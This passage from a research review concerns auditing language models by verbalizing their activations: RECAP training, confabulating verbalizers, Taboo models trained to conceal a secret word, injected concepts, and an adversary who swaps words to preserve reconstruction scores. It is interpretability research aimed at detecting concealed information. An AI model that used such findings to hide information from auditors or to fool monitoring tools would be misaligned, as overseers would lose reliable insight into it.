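The first tests used the small models trained on template stories, where ordinary NLAs had developed private codes. With RECAP, fresh probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs, and the next-token loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The text from new NLAs gave those facts correctly almost every time, and the NLAs developed no codes. In the story about Mia, the verbalizer's text now correctly included the forest and the compass, and changing either one lowered the reconstruction score by about a third.

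However, the verbalizer kept inventing later events in the story, which the activation could not contain. In one check, RECAP reduced false claims about earlier events from 733 out of 1,200 to zero, but false claims about later events went from 698 out of 800 to 706. RECAP supplied the missing facts but didn't teach the verbalizer to make no claim when it had no information.

The experimenter then continued training Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The heads had to identify which words from a fixed list had appeared in the last 64 tokens, and which of them, if any, was eight tokens back. The probe score in the table is the chance that a probe ranks a text with a given word above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

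| Words on the list | Increase in next-token loss | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | 0.77–0.80 |
| 64 | 0.010 nats | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | 0.14–0.20 nats | 0.97–0.99 |

Keeping 64 words readable worsened the model's predictions by an amount too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 13 to 18 percent, a serious loss for a language model. Keeping even a modest vocabulary readable may therefore substantially worsen predictions in a model this small. Nobody has measured the effect in a large one.

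Only part of the gain carried over to the text. Of the words named by the verbalizer for the RECAP model, 44 percent had occurred, compared with 6 percent for the ordinary model. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80 percent of the time. A larger reconstructor, a direct reward for true claims and several other changes didn't close the gap. At least for these small models, making information readable is not enough to get a verbalizer to write it down.

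The experimenter suggests using a probe to check the verbalizer. In one test, an adversary replaced a true word in a description with whichever false word best preserved the reconstruction score. This removed about 87 percent of the penalty that a random false word causes. A probe on the RECAP model could still separate true words from false ones, with a score of 0.952. On the ordinary model, the probe did no better than chance.

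### Whether it is still the same model

RECAP can't help an auditor explain an existing model. It changes the weights, so its descriptions would be about a different model, and the experimenter states that it can't be added to a frozen model. This is less of a problem if a developer uses RECAP from the start and releases the resulting model, because the audited model is then the released one.

Even then, the heads might make the model store a fact in a readable copy that it never uses. When the experimenter transplanted activations at the layer the heads read, the model's behaviour barely changed. A model could keep this copy accurate while doing its reasoning elsewhere, so only a steering or ablation test could show that the model relies on the copy.

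The effect also fades when training continues without the heads. After 250 steps, probe scores for the chosen words had dropped from above 0.98 to about 0.84, and after 2,000 steps they were close to the ordinary model's. Applying the heads at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. For words outside the list, RECAP gave no advantage in catching false claims. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what should be readable and have correct labels for it. Labels for words can be taken directly from the text, but nobody has a comparable source of labels for a model's hidden intentions.

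### Secret words and injected concepts

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* changes the verbalizer's input but keeps the target the same. The paper's standard NLA reads only layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but two of the tests check for information that may be clearer at other layers.

The first test uses 20 Taboo models, each concealing a secret word. For 100 prompts per model, the verbalizer describes the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. A judge sees only the description and gets three guesses at the word. For six of the words, including "snow", "moon" and "flag", the judge did better when the verbalizer received an activation from an early layer, although the verbalizer was trained only on activations from layer 24.

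For the second test, the researchers built steering vectors for 58 concepts. They added one at layer 12 while Qwen processed an unrelated document, let the later layers run, and checked whether the verbalizer's description mentioned the concept. Nothing in the document suggests the concept, so a mention is good evidence that the verbalizer got it from the activation. The standard NLA's descriptions mentioned the concept more often for activations from layer 12 or 18 than for those from layer 24.

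Part of the explanation may be that each layer adds to the residual stream, and an NLA keeps only the direction of the total. Suppose the concept's vector stays unchanged at length 1 while the whole stream grows to length 4 by layer 24. The vector then accounts for only a sixteenth of the squared length. Later layers might also use up the concept or convert it into a prediction about the next word.

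Reading an earlier layer is not always better, though. For 316 false claims from its audit, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* searched for the true word in Qwen2.5-7B's activations with the logit lens, which scores an activation directly against the vocabulary. The true word was among the top 50 for 0.6 percent of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1 percent near the end of the model.

### Reading 28 layers at once

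The researchers then trained a verbalizer that receives a token's activations from 28 layers (8 to 35), while the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This NLA was better than the standard one at detecting injected concepts and the six secret words that were clearer in early layers. It did about as well or better on the other tests. The researchers note that its success with injected concepts is unsurprising, because it can now read the layer where they inserted the concept.

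The verbalizer still gets no direct reward for mentioning something at layer 12 that leaves no trace at layer 24. Two attempts to fix this by having the reconstructor also rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 brought no clear benefit.

Giving the verbalizer information from earlier tokens had mixed results. A weighted average of all the earlier activations at layer 24 helped one version identify when a book was written but made little difference elsewhere. Another version received the activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions typically repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system, so a verbalizer with more input can get much of its reward by copying.

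Averaging activations over a stretch of text would reduce the compute needed to read long transcripts, but it suits only some kinds of information. Secret words were most visible at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted them. Averaging worked better in a test where Qwen needed a broken tool and made up the result. Descriptions sometimes revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records", and did so more often when the average covered more of the made-up passage. Results on this test varied a lot between training runs, so the researchers didn't use it to rank NLAs.

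### A judge that checks claims against the text

The same researchers tried to reduce confabulation by having Claude Opus 4.8 score descriptions during training. Claude saw the text and four continuations that the model might write. It rewarded specific, correct claims and penalised false ones.

When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university, which was less wrong but also less informative. The researchers therefore used the judge only for a final 50 iterations. Claims about the text then became substantially more accurate, and vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale.

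The one clear loss was in detecting injected concepts, probably because of how the judge works. An injected concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a judge that reads only the text may mark a correct report as an invention. Rewarding agreement with the text can therefore train the verbalizer to omit information that a model has but doesn't state, which is what an auditor most wants to find.

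*Faithful Activation Verbalization* also rewards agreement with the original text, based on how well the recovered text preserves its gist, details, and names and numbers. With Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of this training raised the score for details from 0.500 to 0.624 and for gist from 0.415 to 0.593. As a side effect, the share of highly repetitive outputs, in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats, rose from 0.6 to 28.4 percent.

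### Different measures of a good description

These proposals measure success differently. Suppose a Taboo model's secret word is "moon", the word doesn't occur in the conversation, and a description states that the text is about the moon. Lek and colleagues would count the claim as unsupported. The audit in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* would test whether changing "moon" affects the reconstruction. The secret-word test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* would count the description as a success. An NLA could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on another, and nobody has yet run the same tests on all three proposals.

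None of the three reports a score for role binding. Lek and colleagues come closest. One of their tests measures whether the correct description of a text leads the judge to the right answer more than a similar text's description does. They illustrate it with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which give opposite answers to the question of who lent the book. But the 658 pairs in the test were similar texts from ordinary datasets, with questions about facts, language or opinions. The researchers didn't create the pairs by swapping roles, and they didn't report results for relations separately.

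The standard NLAs improved on these pairs during training. The judge was at chance without a description, but late in training the right description raised the typical probability of the correct answer to between 68 and 82 percent. Flow-NLA did about as well, so its richer reward brought no visible advantage in distinguishing similar texts.

In theory, Flow-NLA should still be better suited to roles. A role might account for only half a percent of the variance, so describing it correctly may add little to the FVE. Its effect on a likelihood depends instead on how many possibilities it rules out. If the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be the agent, and the two cases form clearly separate clusters, a description that identifies the agent could raise the log-likelihood by up to 0.69 nats, however small the role's share of the variance. The trained reconstructor would have to learn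 to tell the clusters apart, which nobody has tested.

The RECAP experiments offer less help. Each template story has only one named character. The heads for Pythia predict which listed words occurred and which one stood eight tokens back, and neither task requires the model to represent who acted on whom. A developer could add heads that predict who acted, but probes can already decode this from the activations of the three models Dawlah and colleagues tested, at least for familiar pairs of people. RECAP might produce a representation of the agent that also works for new pairs, but the verbalizer would still have to learn to put it into words.
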